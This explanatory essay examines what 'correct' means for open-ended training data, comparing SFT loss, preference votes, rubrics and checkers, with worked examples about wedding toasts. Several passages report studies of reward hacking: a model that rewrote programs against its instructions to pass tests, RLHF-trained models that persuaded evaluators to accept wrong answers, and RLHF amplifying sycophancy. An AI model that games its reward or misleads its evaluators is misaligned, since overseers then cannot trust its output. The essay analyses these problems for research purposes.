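# Correctness in Open-Ended Training Data, and What Fine-Tuning on Such Data Does to a Language Model

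## What is open-ended training data, and why does it have no answer key?

Open-ended training data consists of instructions paired with responses, where each instruction allows many different responses and has no reference answer. "Help me write a toast for my sister's wedding" and "What should I know before I move to Lisbon?" are two such instructions. Developers use millions of these pairs to turn a language model into a chat assistant. They mix them with verifiable tasks, mostly mathematics and programming, where a known answer or a test shows whether a response is right.

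A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It may answer a question or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect instructions, attach an example response to each, and continue training the model so that it gives those responses a higher probability. The aim is instruction following, which means replying to what the person asked in the form they asked for.

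The quantity that SFT makes smaller, its loss, is short enough to write out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ is its example response, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y_i$ when given $x_i$. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens before it.

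Suppose an example response contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", and the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.2. If the year is a single token, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. These numbers would be the same if the bridge had actually opened in 1934. The loss measures only how closely the model matches the example response, so truth and quality affect training only through whoever wrote or chose that response. The model also gets no credit for an equally good response that isn't in the dataset.

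Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right in the Right Way* that SFT imitates the structure of human work "without optimizing for correctness". Their evidence comes from a verifiable task, used here as a stand-in for tasks nobody can check. They fine-tuned a model on human repairs to 22,000 faulty programs. It learned to make small edits, like the human programmers, but struggled to produce more working repairs. Their explanation is that every example shows the size of an edit but leaves its correctness implicit.

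### Where the example responses come from

Because the loss takes the example response as its target, it matters who wrote that response. Paid writers are the traditional source. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) describe a collection made for a Polish government project. It has 47,295 human-authored instructions, of which they have released only a subset. The annotators did not write all of this material from scratch. They adapted part of it from open datasets, correcting many simplistic or erroneous entries, and for some dialogues they edited text written by early versions of the project's own models. Pęzik and colleagues also remark that human writers now have to learn the style of language models to write such data.

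Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset first released in 2023. According to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), it contains 161,443 messages in 66,497 branching conversations, with quality ratings. It is old for the field but still in use, as the Olmo 3 figures below show.

Logs of real use supply far more. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) recounts that the developers of WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. WildChat-4.8M contains 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. In such a log, people wrote the prompts and a model wrote the responses, so the log only records what people ask for, not how they would answer. The total also overstates how much distinct material the log contains. After removing duplicates and overlap with an earlier release, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators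 for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) had about a million English conversations, and filtering out those with frequently repeated wording left 247,830.

The largest source today is a stronger model used to generate responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, lists 4.9 million general chat examples with responses by the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Another 4.6 million use prompts from WildChat and a similar log, LMSYS, with responses by GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen models. In all of these examples, the model reasons at length before it answers. The LIMA dataset, by contrast, has only 1,000 examples.

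Developers can also convert existing documents into pairs. *FineInstructions* (2026) fits instruction templates to web pages and derives the answers from those pages. It produces about three pairs per page, and the larger of its two collections yields roughly 300 billion tokens. The project used the pairs to train models from scratch, not for SFT, but the same question about truth applies, because a pair made this way is at best as reliable as its source page.

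In practice, developers combine these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, gives a full breakdown of the 2,152,112 SFT prompts for its chat version, which include 302,406 from WildChat, 99,987 from the multilingual Aya collection and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Where the existing responses came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the developers replaced them with responses from GPT-4.1. The new responses were probably better, but the targets changed because a newer model had become available, and no one had established that the old responses were wrong or that the new ones were right.

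### Why the key is missing

For some instructions, such as "Write a short poem about rain," judging the response is a matter of taste. Two readers could know everything about rain and the person asking and still prefer different poems. People do hold poems to standards, but no fact would settle the disagreement.

Other instructions have many equally good answers. Thousands of menus would satisfy "Plan five vegetarian dinners, each under 600 calories", and a dietitian could confirm that any one of them does. Answers can therefore be checked even when there is no single reference answer, just as countless different programs can pass the same tests. Having many good answers is a problem specific to SFT, because its loss rewards only the menu in the dataset.

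Other instructions have a true answer that nobody has checked. A response to "Write a short biography of the botanist Anna Atkins" will contain dates, places and titles that are either right or wrong. Most of them could be checked in an archive, but the dataset has no key because nobody did this, usually because of the cost. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* contains an example from programming. For coding prompts that came with tests, the developers kept only the responses whose code passed. For the rest, they generally kept the longer responses, on the assumption that length reflects more thorough analysis. The code in those responses is also either right or wrong, and somebody could have written the missing tests.

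Finally, a response can mix checkable and uncheckable parts. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a WildChat conversation in which a user asks for "a fake lawsuit for 2 dollars" over a punch in an Ontario park. The model wrote a mock pleading under the "Torture Act, RSO 1990". A reader can check Ontario's statutes and find that no such act exists, but whether the pleading is funny is a matter of taste.

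Much of the argument about open-ended data depends on the difference between "unchecked" and "uncheckable" text. An unchecked biography could be checked with more money and effort, but a poem about rain is uncheckable because there is no correct poem to compare it with. SFT ignores this difference, since the loss treats the tokens of an invented date and an odd metaphor alike as targets to reproduce.

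Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal version of a closely related distinction. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as $R^* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the target output. $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the output, and $I(X;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If the prompt fixes the output completely, $R^* = 1$. Otherwise the shortfall splits in two:

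$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable gap $\delta_r$ comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a fact in a database or a user's stated preferences, and supplying it closes the gap. The subjective gap $\delta_u$ comes from matters with no fixed value, and nothing closes it. From this Majumdar derives three classes of task:

| Class | Gap | His examples |
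|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | none | arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | $\delta_r$ only | factual questions, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | some $\delta_u$ | creative writing, open-ended advice |

His resolvable gap concerns what the prompt leaves out, whereas an unchecked example response is one that nobody compared with the facts, so the match with training data is not exact. Looking things up would help in both cases, though not with taste. The scheme is weaker where it puts whole kinds of task into one class. It counts open-ended advice as unverifiable, yet advice on moving to Lisbon will include visa rules, which can be checked. His empirical support is also thin. He observes that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum and reads this as a sign of irreducible subjectivity, but the graders'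 habits could produce the same plateau.

### Judgements in place of a key

Where there is no answer key, developers can still ask which of two responses is better. Preference data records a prompt, two or more responses, and the rater's choice. A large public example comes from compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes its July 2026 release, which has 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 human reactions. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the project's own paper, responses from proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. Some developers don't use a rater. For part of its preference data, the *Olmo 3* team had a large model write the "chosen" response and a much smaller model of the same family write the "rejected"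 one, and assumed the first was better.

Developers train a reward model on preference data to give any response a single score. The model generalizes from a limited number of recorded choices to responses that no rater has seen.

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the prompt being answered. The distinction between AI judges and reward models has blurred. For NVIDIA's latest models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a "generative" reward model, which is a language model that writes out its assessment. This model compares each response with a fixed response from another company's model, and the developers average its scores over the separate rubrics.

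In reinforcement learning on a score, the model writes its own responses, a reward model or AI judge (or a test, for verifiable tasks) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike the SFT loss, this objective includes a term meant to represent quality. However, *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that even when a judge writes a detailed critique, standard training uses only the final score, so it can't distinguish between two responses with equal scores.

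### Where recent papers draw the line

The terms "verifiable" and "non-verifiable" are used mostly in reinforcement learning, because the method needs a way to score responses. Papers agree on which tasks clearly belong in each category but differ on why. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call a task verifiable when correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also treats non-verifiable tasks as lacking a strict notion of correctness, so its judge compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them one by one.

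Other papers separate open-ended data from the rest by whether answers are easy to check. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) uses "hard-to-verify" for domains that lack reference solutions and a standard answer format, and where evaluation is slow and expensive. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) is stricter. Its developers trained a classifier to select questions whose final answer a small program could check. The classifier predicts only whether such a program could check an answer, not whether the answer is correct. The developers prefer a precise reward on fewer tasks to a noisy one that treats similar wording as correctness.

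The Atkins biography is largely verifiable under the first definition, since its dates are either right or wrong. It is not verifiable by the financial paper's test, because no small program can grade a paragraph of prose. When a paper calls data "non-verifiable", it can mean that the answers cannot be checked or only that nobody has checked them, and a reader has to look at the tasks to find out which. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle term, "semi-verifiable", which is arguably the most accurate of the labels, for medical, legal and financial tasks that a language model grades.

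Many ordinary requests belong in that middle, but whether they are a minority or a majority depends on how they are counted. Joko and colleagues sampled 3,000 English WildChat conversations, excluding mathematics and coding. Users asked directly for information in 33.5% of their messages, for creative writing in 18.8% and for editing in 15.8%. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to extract factual claims from the responses and mark those worth checking against an outside source. By their conservative estimates, 18% to 51% of the conversations contained at least one such claim; by a looser estimate, up to 76% did. The range is wide because one extraction method found nearly three times as many claims as the other in the same responses. Two of the researchers labelled 200 claims by hand and agreed only moderately to substantially on which needed checking. The figures show that responses to requests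 for a story or a polished profile regularly contain factual claims, though a claim worth checking may still be true.

The mixture also occurs in verifiable tasks. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing tests on the faulty programs, it passed more tests by rewriting the code from scratch, which the prompt had told it not to do. The tests could confirm that the new program worked, but they could not measure the extra work for a programmer who wanted one line fixed and now had to read an unfamiliar program.

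## What can "correct" mean when there is no answer key?

Without an answer key, calling a response "correct" could mean that its claims are true, that it obeys the stated constraints, that people prefer it, or that it scores well against a list of weighted criteria. It could also mean that the response resembles the work of skilled writers, or that it improves a model trained on it. A response often meets some of these six standards and fails others.

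In an invented example, someone asks a model for a toast to their sister on her wedding day, in at most 100 words, with one true fact about octopuses. Response A is 98 words long, addresses the sister, and mentions that an octopus has three hearts, but it is flat. Response B is moving and also addresses the sister, but it is 130 words long and its best line relies on the false claim that octopuses mate for life.

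### The share of claims that are true

If a response makes $T$ factual claims and $F$ of them are supported by evidence, its factual precision is $F/T$. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measures this with VeriScore. VeriScore uses a language model to extract the checkable claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses a model to decide whether the evidence supports it. Good wishes to the couple don't count as claims, so if each toast makes only its octopus claim, A scores 1 and B scores 0.

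Precision doesn't measure what a response leaves out, so a biography with one true sentence scores as well as one with fifty. Penalizing omissions would require a list of everything a good response should contain, and for most prompts nobody has one. As a workaround, VeriScore divides $F$ by the median number of claims in responses to similar prompts, but Chen and colleagues rejected this because the result can exceed 1.

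Precision also doesn't measure relevance. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision but contained almost no information about Wildes.

An answer supported by search results can also be false, because search results can be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a response faithful if it agrees with the documents supplied, and correct if it is factually accurate. In one of its examples, someone asks when the novel *1984* was written. The supporting document correctly states that it was published in 1949, and the model answers that George Orwell wrote it in 1949. Orwell wrote it in 1948, so the model has confused the year of publication with the year of writing.

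An answer can be faithful, correct, both or neither. If the person asking for the toast had pasted in an article claiming that octopuses mate for life, B would be faithful but incorrect. A would be correct but unfaithful if the article denied that octopuses have three hearts. To separate the two properties in real answers, Ma and colleagues had one group of annotators compare each sentence with its documents. Another annotator then judged whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works where needed. About 13% of the 93,322 sentences, all from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine, were incorrect.

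Which property matters depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary of an article wants it to be faithful to the article, even if the article is mistaken, while someone who asks a question about octopuses wants a true answer.

### Explicit constraints

Some instructions contain requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit or a number of bullet points. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested these with a program called the IFEval validator in *AM-Thinking-v1*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Beike. The validator receives a list of constraints for each prompt and returns true or false for each constraint. The response earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

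A passes the toast's word limit check and B fails. The program only returns pass or fail, so B would get the same result at 101 words.

Checking explicit constraints with a program is the most reliable of the six measurements and also the narrowest. One of Ji and colleagues' example prompts asks for tips on managing stress in a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and under 100 words, and also contains a stray passage about Bitcoin. The validator counts only bullets and words, so three short bullets about Bitcoin would get full marks. A program can also find the word "octopus" in a toast, but it needs outside information to check whether a claim in the toast is true.

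### What people prefer

Here the better response is the one that more people choose. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a number $r$ and relates the numbers to choices as follows:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Developers train the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If seven of ten raters prefer B, the best-fitting score for B is higher than the other toast's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the scores were equal, the formula would give each toast a probability of 0.5.

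The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so no point on the scale means "acceptable", and two very bad toasts could also be 0.85 apart. The formula also makes the strong assumption that preferences are consistent across pairs. If a third toast beat B by the same seven to three, the model would predict that about 84% of raters would choose it over A, regardless of how raters actually chose when they saw the two together.

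Ten votes is also a small sample. Even if raters as a whole had no preference between the toasts, at least seven out of ten would pick B about 17% of the time.

A vote doesn't record the voter's reason either. The three people who chose A may have known about octopuses, counted the words or disliked sentiment, and the score would be 0.85 in every case. Raters who don't know that B's claim is false can't mark B down for it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factual ones, and that annotators favoured more assertive responses. The models it used are old by now, but the second finding may still hold because it is about the annotators.

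### A score against weighted criteria

With a rubric, a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the toast, a rubric might have four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
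|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| The octopus fact is true | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| Addresses the sister | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Warm | no | yes | 2 | 4 |
| **Score of A** | | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| **Score of B** | | | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

A wins under version 1 and B wins under version 2, although every yes and no stays the same. They tie when warmth has a weight of 3, the combined weight of the two criteria that only A meets. The weights therefore determine the ranking, and nothing in either toast can show which weights are right.

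Leaving the weights equal is also a choice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where, with equal weights, a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. If someone split "warm" into "moving", "personal" and "affectionate" and gave every criterion a weight of 1, B would beat A by four points to three.

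*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, prevents this by giving each category a fixed share of the score, however many criteria it contains. When every criterion applies, the weight of a single criterion ranges from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation. That ordering is sensible, but the developers chose the numbers behind it by judgement.

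Developers can at least compare such judgements with other people's. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as a testable claim about importance and measures how closely their order matches an expert panel's. Yang and colleagues instead derive weights by showing a language model each pair of criteria, in both orders, and having it pick the more important one. They record its choices in a matrix and take the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. The ratios between these weights fit the comparisons as a whole. The toast's four criteria would need twelve comparisons.

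In tests on six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred response of each pair more often than equal weights did. The gains were modest, ranging from 1.3 percentage points (80.5% to 81.8%) to 4.2 points (72.0% to 76.2%), and the researchers tuned two settings separately for each benchmark. The test also assumes that recorded preferences correctly reflect what matters. If raters overlook false claims, weights that match their choices will tend to undervalue truth.

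Rubrics can include faults as well as merits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give faults negative weights and award the points when the response avoids them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k v_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-v_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

It makes no difference for A and B whether the rubric rewards a true octopus fact or penalizes a false one, but it would for a toast that doesn't mention octopuses. That toast would fail under the first wording and pass under the second.

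A rubric measures only the qualities written into it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubric scores and found that strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A later section covers this kind of training in detail.

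### Likeness to what skilled people write

A response could also count as good if it resembles what capable people write for the same task. Developers could measure this by asking readers to tell the model's responses from human ones, training a classifier to do so, or computing how probable the response is under a model trained on skilled writing. The SFT loss is a crude version of the last method, since it measures likeness to a single example.

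B probably does better here, because people who are good at toasts try to move the guests. Its false claim would do little harm, since good speakers repeat charming untruths about animals and wedding guests rarely check them. The extra 30 words might even help if most admired toasts are longer than 100 words.

The standard depends on whom developers count as skilled. Best men, comedians and novelists would write very different toasts, and B might resemble only one group's. The reference group may also be changing, because Pęzik and colleagues remarked that people who write training data now have to learn the style of language models. An original response also does badly by this standard, because nobody skilled has written anything like it yet.

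Likeness can also be superficial. For example, Damani and colleagues' model made small edits that were often ineffective. Tests can reveal this kind of failure in programs, but no such tests exist for toasts. The later section on rewards for judged quality also covers training on likeness to human writing.

### Usefulness for training

The last standard looks at what a response does to a model. If $D$ is a set of training data and $Q$ is the score that a model earns on some test after training, then the value of adding response $y$ is:

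$$U(y) = Q(D \cup \{y\}) - Q(D)$$

On this view, a response with an error could be better than a flawless one if the model improves more by training on it. A response's value depends on the model, the other data and the test, so it can't be judged from the response alone. Response A might help a model that ignores word limits and do nothing for one that already obeys them. The effect of a single toast among millions of examples would be far too small to measure.

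In practice, researchers compare whole datasets or scoring rules. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, then fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt with the highest precision, meaning the share of claims that were supported. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Whether those examples were useful or harmful therefore depends on whether the aim was fewer errors or more information.

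Yang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on rubric scores and varied the rubric weights. One small model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with their own weights. This comparison measures the usefulness of a scoring rule, not of a particular response. It also shows that the standard is circular, because "improves" needs its own definition, and here it means that the AI judge prefers the model's responses more often after training. The section on choosing examples discusses which of the other standards best predicts training benefit.

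### Combining the standards

Since each measurement misses so much, developers tend to add several together. The scheme in *AM-Thinking-v1* is about as simple as possible. For prompts without objective criteria, a reward model gives each response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the reward is their average:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{help}} + S_{\text{corr}} + S_{\text{coher}}}{3}$$

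The correctness score in this formula is a model's estimate. Nobody looks anything up.

Suppose the reward model gave A scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, and B scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, so that both averaged 0.70. Ji and colleagues' training method samples 16 responses to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. It would therefore treat a dull, accurate toast and a moving, inaccurate one alike. Weighting the scores equally also doesn't guarantee that they have equal influence. If most responses get nearly the same coherence score while helpfulness varies widely, helpfulness will largely determine which ones training reinforces.

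Chen and colleagues combined three of the standards with explicit weights:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{judge prefers the response})$$

The terms measure precision, detail and preference over the original model's response. The 1 added to $T$ prevents division by zero, but it also makes the precision term favour detail somewhat, since a response with one true claim scores 0.5 and a response with fifty scores 0.98. As with the toast, the results depend on the weights. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of supported claims per response from 32.8 to 44.2 and left precision at 67%, but the win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% to 45.7%.

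Such rewards may not work as well outside the original experiments. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a smaller-budget rerun of a method with the same precision term. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual prompts, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the responses became less detailed. The smaller budget may explain some of the shortfall.

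The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines measures of factuality with a preference score, a format reward and a length penalty.

Any sum of this kind lets a response make up for a serious failure with other merits. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality* measures this with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that an expert panel considers essential. If truth were the only essential criterion for the toast, a response that got the octopus wrong could keep up to 0.67 of the score under version 1 of the weights and 0.75 under version 2.

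Adding scores also assumes that the criteria are independent, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out. In B, truth and warmth aren't independent, because the warmth comes from the line about mating for life. Correcting that claim would remove what the seven raters liked.

Developers can avoid this trade by making some criteria mandatory, as Ji and colleagues do with explicit constraints. If a response had to meet the truth and length criteria to earn any reward, B would score 0 no matter how moving it was. But a page of gibberish would also score 0, so the reward would not train the model to prefer B to gibberish.

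### What feedback corrects a model towards

The standards also matter because training moves a model towards whichever one determines the reward. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that rater approval and a checker's verdict correct a model towards different things.

Feedback can correct an error only if the error changes the feedback. Suppose that the raters don't know how octopuses mate. They approve of B as much as they would if its claim were true, so training on their approval does nothing to discourage the claim. A checker that looks the claim up gives B a lower score, so training on that score does discourage it. Training therefore corrects a model towards whatever the feedback measures, whether that is the raters' approval or what the checker tests. The two kinds of feedback correct the same errors only where raters notice the errors that the checker would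 find and give lower ratings because of them.

Reynolds's clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If raters like agreement, a sycophantic model has learned exactly what its training rewarded, so Reynolds describes it as accurately tracking the wrong target.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this case into mathematics. Let $g$ be 1 when a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't, let $r$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pursues the reward. When $\beta$ is small, training changes the frequency of such responses by approximately:

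$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

The covariance is positive when responses that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than responses that correct it, and training then makes agreement more common. If the reward comes from preference data, a positive covariance can simply reflect what raters chose. With a proof checker or a set of tests, it means that somebody specified the checker or tests badly. Shapira and colleagues found a positive covariance for a nontrivial fraction of the benchmark prompts they examined.

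Reynolds adds two qualifications that matter for testing the argument. A rater who consults records before voting can correct a model towards the truth, while a checker corrects it only towards the criterion it covers, and its tests may be incomplete. Whether a judgement corrects a model towards the truth depends on the information behind it, not on whether a person or a program makes it.

Experiments support this qualified version better than a plain contrast between people and checkers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers as a stand-in for tasks without them. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with a reward model built from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. After training, human evaluators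 accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%.

The evaluators had only three minutes per question, but they earned more for correct verdicts, so they were trying to judge whether the answers were true. Training had made the model better at persuading them. Evaluators who care about correctness can therefore still approve wrong answers. More time or better tools might reduce these errors.

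In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from a checker that gave credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The checker used only these tests because human evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple ones. Training with this narrow checker had the same effect as training with a fallible rater. Approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness on the full set of tests barely improved.

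Chen and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. When they rewarded a model for precision alone, its precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and it stated more supported facts than before. But some of the facts had little to do with the question, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's responses to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Rewarding GPT-4o's preference as well raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points, so in this case a model could approach both targets even though they differed. The study had no human raters.

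Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained three versions of the same model, one with a preference reward, one with a correctness checker and one with both, then had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. "Wins" and "losses" count how often GPT-4.1 rated an answer more or less useful than the original model's.

| Test set | Training reward | Fully correct answers | Average share of correct sentences | Wins / losses |
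|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 hard search queries | none | 48 | 88.8% | – |
| | preference | 53 | 86.7% | 34 / 28 |
| | checker | 50 | 88.8% | 33 / 27 |
| | both | 59 | 91.6% | 43 / 20 |
| 100 questions from the CRUD dataset | none | 66 | 90.8% | – |
| | preference | 76 | 91.8% | 76 / 6 |
| | checker | 84 | 89.5% | 79 / 7 |
| | both | 86 | 94.9% | 85 / 3 |

The results don't show that the two rewards had clearly different effects. If they had, the preference reward should have done better on usefulness and the checker on correctness. On the search queries, the two rewards produced nearly equal usefulness, and the preference reward produced slightly more answers that were fully correct. On the CRUD questions, the checker produced more answers that were fully correct but a lower share of correct sentences.

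This is weak evidence against the argument, however, because the two rewards weren't cleanly separate. The preference reward compared each answer with one that the checker had already scored as perfect. The checker was also a language model, and it was not very good at finding errors. Its F1 score on incorrect sentences, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its flags that are right, was about 0.34 out of 1. With test sets this small, a gap of three or four answers could also be due to chance. The combined reward did best on every measure, so the table is clearer evidence for using both rewards than for what either one does alone.

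### When preference may be all there is

Reynolds's argument works only if there is a standard of correctness that people's approval can fail to match. The octopus claim obviously has one, but for the warmth of the toast it is harder to say what the standard would be, other than the responses of people who hear it.

A defender of preference can therefore argue that, in matters of taste, there is no fact beyond what people would choose if they understood the options. Raters can still go wrong because they are hurried, skip the second half or miss a reference, but these are failures of information or attention that a better-informed preference would correct. Once raters know everything relevant, the argument goes, they can't be wrong. Majumdar's subjective gap is a similar idea, since no additional information closes it.

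Reynolds discusses a related view of fine-tuning from Ruyant, who holds that the norms of appropriateness developers tune a model towards determine what the model represents. Reynolds partly agrees, because the people who set the norms also set the purpose, but denies that approval alone can correct a model about the world.

The seven raters who preferred B weren't fully informed, because they didn't know that octopuses don't mate for life. Some might change their minds on learning this, particularly if they imagine a marine biologist among the guests. They might also want to know whether the sister enjoys sentiment. Their votes therefore don't establish that B is better, even as a matter of taste. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to give the raters this information and ask again.

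The raters might still split seven to three. A defender of the view can accept this and conclude that B suits some listeners and A suits others, with no further fact about which toast is better. Critics will reply that people argue about taste and sometimes think a majority is wrong, for instance when it admires a cliché. The defender can answer that the admirers weren't fully informed, because they would tire of the cliché if they had heard more toasts. But if the defender counts everyone who still likes the cliché as under-informed, however many toasts they have heard, then the defender is using a standard of quality other than preference to decide who is informed.

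Even if the view is right, it applies to only part of the toast, because raters have no special authority over how many words it contains or how octopuses behave. Developers could check those separately and ask for preferences only among toasts that pass. The seven-to-three vote instead records one overall choice, so a reward model trained on it learns that B is better but not why.

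## How far do people and AI judges agree on which response is better?

Splits like the seven-to-three vote over the toasts are common. In recent studies, two people who compare the same pair of responses choose the same one between about 54% and 80% of the time, depending on the people and the task. Choosing at random would give 50%. AI judges agree with people on ordinary chat about as often as people agree with each other, but in one test of creative writing they agreed with people only slightly more often than they would by chance.

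### Agreement between people

A percentage means little without the rate that chance alone would produce. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater used the same proportion of each label but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from reviews of research papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of the comments, but kappa was only 0.28. They marked most comments as correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

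For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets for general chat. Four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Two other papers used expert ratings. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), and up to three medical professionals rated answers about maternal health for *MATRI* (2026).

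In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared literary excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from older studies, including one in which comedians rated jokes and one in which annotators checked factual claims.

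| What people judged | Raters per item | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of factual claims | 5 | 0.68 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |
| Correctness of maternal-health answers | 1–3 experts | 0.45 | *MATRI* |
| Better of two research reports | 3 experts | 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* |
| Better-written excerpt, trained writers | not stated | 0.41 | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
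| Better of two chat responses, HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Better of two chat responses, MultiPref | 4 | 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Originality of jokes | 3 comedians | 0.19 | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* |
| Communication quality of maternal-health answers | 1–3 experts | 0.14 | *MATRI* |
| Better-written excerpt, general readers | not stated | 0.08 | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

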